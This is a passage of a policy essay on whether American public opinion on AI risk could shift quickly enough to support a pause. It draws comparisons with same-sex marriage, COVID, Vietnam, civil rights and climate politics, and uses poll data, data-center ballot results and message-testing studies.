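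Elmore could reply that AI starts from a much better position than same-sex marriage did in 1988, because a pause may already have majority support. On this view, the useful precedent is the late part of the marriage story, such as the two-year turnaround in New York's senate.

I think that reply is mostly right about public support, but it shifts the burden to salience.

At 1.76 points a year, the share who named AI in the Echelon poll would grow from 4% to about 9% in three years. Salience can rise far faster, as it did for civil rights in 1963, but that rise depended on the events of that year.

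### COVID as a faster precedent

Some people who worry about AI risk prefer a precedent in which events changed public opinion. The online essay *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* argues that today's polls are a poor guide because people have not yet seen the technology they would fear. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with human-like goals and the ability to act on them. The essay takes its comparison with COVID from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who observed that public attitudes to the disease "turned on a dime".

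The proposed mechanism is a chain reaction. A few people became very concerned about the virus and forcefully urged others to be concerned too, citing the evidence, and average attitudes changed dramatically within weeks. According to the essay, the same could happen with AI if people encountered systems that were visibly independent and persistent but not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Large job losses might also set it off. Many expert doubters could change their minds as well, because their real disagreement is often about timing, and a visible breakthrough would settle that.

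This fits a three-year deadline much better than marriage does. It also fits the polls, since the one big jump in Pew's surveys followed the release of a product that people could try for themselves. The political analyst Lakshya Jain made a similar point when discussing The Argument's poll. Jain said that surveys taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

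The weakness is that campaigners cannot control when the evidence appears. A frightening but survivable event has to come before a catastrophic one, and people have to recognize it as evidence of the danger. Companies already release models that they admit they may not be able to control, according to Axios, but none of the repeated polls shows a COVID-like turn yet. A sudden scare also might not lead to a pause. The essay favors a government takeover of the most advanced projects and warns that a severe slowdown in the United States alone could let China take the lead.

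## The case that the comparison fails, and the replies

Many Americans found out that someone they already liked was gay and later came to support same-sex marriage. People can't have similar personal contact with a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If such contact drove the change in opinion on same-sex marriage, the precedent may not apply to AI risk.

### Personal contact

Most evidence for contact theory comes from comparing people who have gay friends with people who don't. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) instead followed the same 1,378 American adults, who answered identical questions in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016. They could support full marriage rights, only civil unions or domestic partnerships, or neither. The study compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so fixed traits such as upbringing could not create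 a false link between having gay friends and supporting same-sex marriage.

When people went from having no gay friends or relatives to having one, their probability of supporting full marriage rights rose by over 20 percentage points. Contact still had an effect when Lee and Mutz allowed for the possibility that some people changed their minds first and made gay friends afterwards.

However, the share of people with a gay friend or relative grew only from 64.0% to 71.3% in those years, which by a rough calculation would add about 1.5 points to support for same-sex marriage. Such contact, declining religiosity and rising education together explained about 4 points of the 13-point rise in support.

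Most of the change seems to have come from something other than contact with gay people, which is encouraging for AI campaigners, but the panel may understate the effect of contact because it started late. The big rise in contact in the *Newsweek* polls came before 2008, and Rosenfeld suggests that its effect "percolated slowly" into people's views. Some of the nine points that Lee and Mutz could not explain may be a delayed effect of people coming out in the 1990s.

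Contact also influenced politicians. After 2004, nearly every legislative district in Massachusetts had married same-sex couples, and campaigners introduced these couples to their representatives, some of whom had never talked to an openly gay person. Rosenfeld thinks these meetings helped the campaign beat opponents who had the governor, the Catholic Church and far more money on their side. Campaigners warning of extinction from AI have no comparable group of constituents to introduce to politicians.

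Familiarity with AI might even work against people trying to raise concern about its risks. Contact reduces prejudice especially well when people get to know each other before learning that they belong to different groups, and most people first meet AI as a helpful chatbot. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that people mostly love playing with their AI tools. If contact theory applies to machines, it predicts that daily use will make people less afraid, but Pew's poll results have held steady since 2023, which suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

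One reply is that cues from elites can substitute for personal experience, a point Rosenfeld takes from the political scientist John Zaller. Before most gay people came out, heterosexual Americans had little besides those cues on which to base their opinions. Americans are in a similar position on AI risk now, so opinion could move quickly if leaders agreed about the danger.

But leaders do not agree, and Lee and Mutz found no evidence that elite cues changed opinion on same-sex marriage. They tested whether Obama had shifted Democrats or African Americans more than other people, and whether Pope Francis's friendlier views had done the same among Catholics, and found support for neither. They also found no larger shift in states that had recently legalized same-sex marriage. These tests would miss a cue that moved everyone equally, but they count against the common story that Obama's endorsement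 won over Black voters in particular.

There is a little direct evidence that argument alone can raise concern about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That is a big shift for one event, but the respondents had chosen to attend and were already very worried.

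Another reply is that AI is becoming something people can experience. In a British survey reported by Euronews (2026), seven in ten people worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses. Data centers are even more visible. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

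These votes were about the local effects of data centers, though, not AI risk. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water, electricity, noise and land use. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) likewise cites anger over utility costs and pollution. A town can ban data centers for these reasons without slowing AI if the company builds elsewhere.

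The online essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, shows that it is much easier to organize people against a data center than against AI risk. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

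### A moral judgment and a forecast

Support for same-sex marriage is mainly a moral judgment about how to treat people, while concern about AI risk is mainly a forecast about a technology that keeps changing. Someone can share all of an AI risk campaigner's values and still think the forecast is wrong, so an appeal to fairness or love would not persuade them.

Warnings of an AI catastrophe also can't be tested the way predictions about same-sex marriage were. Within a few years of the first same-sex weddings in Massachusetts, anyone could see that the opponents' predictions had failed. If several years pass without an AI catastrophe, the warnings will look exaggerated even if the danger is growing, and if one happens, it will be too late to campaign.

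Even if an AI safety campaign were succeeding, it would be hard to tell. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, compares AI safety with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and measure their progress by the number of deaths. No such number exists for the risk of extinction, whereas Freedom to Marry could count the states that allowed same-sex marriage.

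But beliefs about a changing situation can move faster than moral beliefs. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose about 4.3 points a year, more than twice Rosenfeld's rate for same-sex marriage. This change was partly about a forecast too, since battlefield setbacks wore down people's expectation that the war could be won.

Vietnam is therefore a closer precedent for AI risk than same-sex marriage. It's also a grimmer one, because opinion changed in response to years of bad news, and American forces did not leave until 1973.

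Civil rights is a more hopeful example. Its salience surged in 1963, the year of the March on Washington, and had faded by 1965. Yet Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. A movement with clear demands was ready to use the public's attention, so that attention did not have to last.

Political will can fade before it produces lasting reform. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that this happened with COVID, although the pandemic did lead to an international agreement and stronger health regulations. The essay argues that AI will be different because people's exposure to it will keep growing. That could keep AI in the news, but people may also get used to it. The essay cites a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. YouGov's American polls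 on extinction show no such collapse, so the drop may reflect the survey's methods more than a change in public opinion.

### Who pays and who decides

Same-sex marriage had almost no material cost for its opponents, whereas an AI pause would cost AI companies and their investors a lot of money and delay whatever benefits better models would bring to everyone else.

Rich opponents did not stop same-sex marriage. Focus on the Family alone took in an average of more than $150 million a year from 1990 to 2010. But AI companies, unlike Focus on the Family, would be defending their own income. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fundraising network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed by April 2026 to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That is more than twice what Freedom to Marry raised in 15 years. The industry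 is not entirely united, since Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that opposes the network.

The public has already beaten the industry once. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, which figures on the right such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn brought into the debate. This shows that public opinion can matter even when an issue is not very salient. But the senators were only preserving the states' power to regulate, which is much easier than halting an industry.

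The objection about who could decide on a pause is harder to answer. A state that legalized same-sex marriage gave couples there most of what they wanted, whatever its neighbors did. The Supreme Court could then extend that right to every state. If one country pauses AI, its people still face the risk from AI built elsewhere, and no court can order other countries to pause.

Campaigners know this. PauseAI (2026) says the protesters at the London march wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. But *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which is sympathetic to mass campaigning, calls an international treaty "relatively unattainable" for now, citing the industry's money and the damage the Trump administration has done to American influence abroad.

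The article instead proposes pressuring the companies through their customers, workers and investors as well as voters. That could work on American companies, and the export-control order against Anthropic in June showed that Washington can act quickly when it wants to. But this pressure would not bind a Chinese developer, so American opinion could change as fast as it did on same-sex marriage and still leave most of this problem unsolved.

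### Whether AI becomes a party issue

Climate change is the precedent campaigners worry about most. It involves scientific warnings, distant harms and a powerful industry, and it became a partisan issue in the United States. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners need to avoid that outcome "at all costs".

Same-sex marriage was a partisan issue too, but for a long time support rose in both parties. Lee and Mutz found that it rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats between 2008 and 2016, partly because Democrats had started higher. The recent decline among Republicans shows that such gains can reverse.

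So far the fight over data centers has not followed party lines closely. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular — and could be a tipping point* reported in April 2026 that opposition often crossed party lines. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reported that critics of data centers won in both parties in the state's August primaries. One was Steve Carra, a Republican state representative who won despite nearly $300,000 of spending against him by groups tied to a utility company.

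By November there were signs that the parties were dividing over data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes data centers as a prominent part of Democratic platforms in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". After the election, Democratic Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to plant forests for all the subpoenas they would receive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). If Democratic leaders keep attacking data centers and Republican leaders defend them, their voters may well follow.

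Leicht wrote in September 2025 that campaigners would make this worse by building a mass movement. He argues that because most people who want AI regulated are not mainly worried about extinction, a broad movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, and those causes could easily take it over.

He also thinks a movement would get stuck on outdated demands. Its members commit to specific policies and treat changes as betrayal, while the policies that would reduce AI risk keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be demanding something unworkable today.

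Finally, Leicht fears that a movement would damage the sincere public support and expert credibility that AI safety already has. Politicians pay attention to public worry because they think it is spontaneous. If opponents can trace it to organizations with wealthy funders, they can dismiss all of it as manufactured. Opponents could also blame moderate groups for the behavior of extremists.

Something close to that last fear came true in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence.

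Leicht's point about changing demands seems to apply less to a pause than to AI safety policy in general. Supporters of same-sex marriage had one simple demand and kept it for decades. "Stop until it is shown to be safe" is nearly as simple, and it does not depend on any particular model. De Simone says PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept the group's proposed solutions, a condition that might limit how far the group drifts. The danger that other causes take over is more serious, since a campaign could win a great deal on data centers and jobs without getting a pause.

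Advocates mostly answer that AI will become political whether or not they organize. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organized constituencies will shape what it does. If people worried about AI risk don't take part, their concerns will be left out. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the same argument but recommends that the campaign deliberately work with both parties.

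After the November elections it is hard to deny that AI is already political, but that doesn't settle how to campaign. Leicht favors narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as workers or artists, and he cites Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. He also admitted to Transformer that he has no solution to the gap in understanding between AI insiders and everyone else.

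### Which harms make people act

If campaigners do seek a mass following, they need to know what would make people join. Social Change Lab set out to test this with experiments. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who tell pollsters they are concerned and the few who act.

In March 2026, the lab ran a trial with 3,467 British adults. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the trial was randomized and registered in advance, and it measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had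 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for. Extinction risk provokes little anger, and it may fit the other two conditions poorly as well.

Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 1,063 respondents and also found that existential risk mobilized people least, but in this study jobs and children mobilized them most. The paper suggests that people push away thoughts of their own death, find it hard to imagine very rapid change, and see no role for themselves in a story where everyone dies.

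Campaigners could change their message, as Freedom to Marry did. But Freedom to Marry's new message still asked voters for same-sex marriage, whereas a campaign about water and electricity bills leads naturally to rules about water and electricity. The essay replies that narrow campaigns can produce broad laws, such as Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and went well beyond the harm that prompted it. The essay acknowledges that its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with what AI risk requires.

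The British results may not carry over to the United States either. Environmental harm was the most effective message in the trial, but it is also the most likely to remind Americans of climate politics. It could bring in the most activists while pushing Republicans away. According to the essay, nobody has yet run a representative experiment in the United States on which AI harms make people act.
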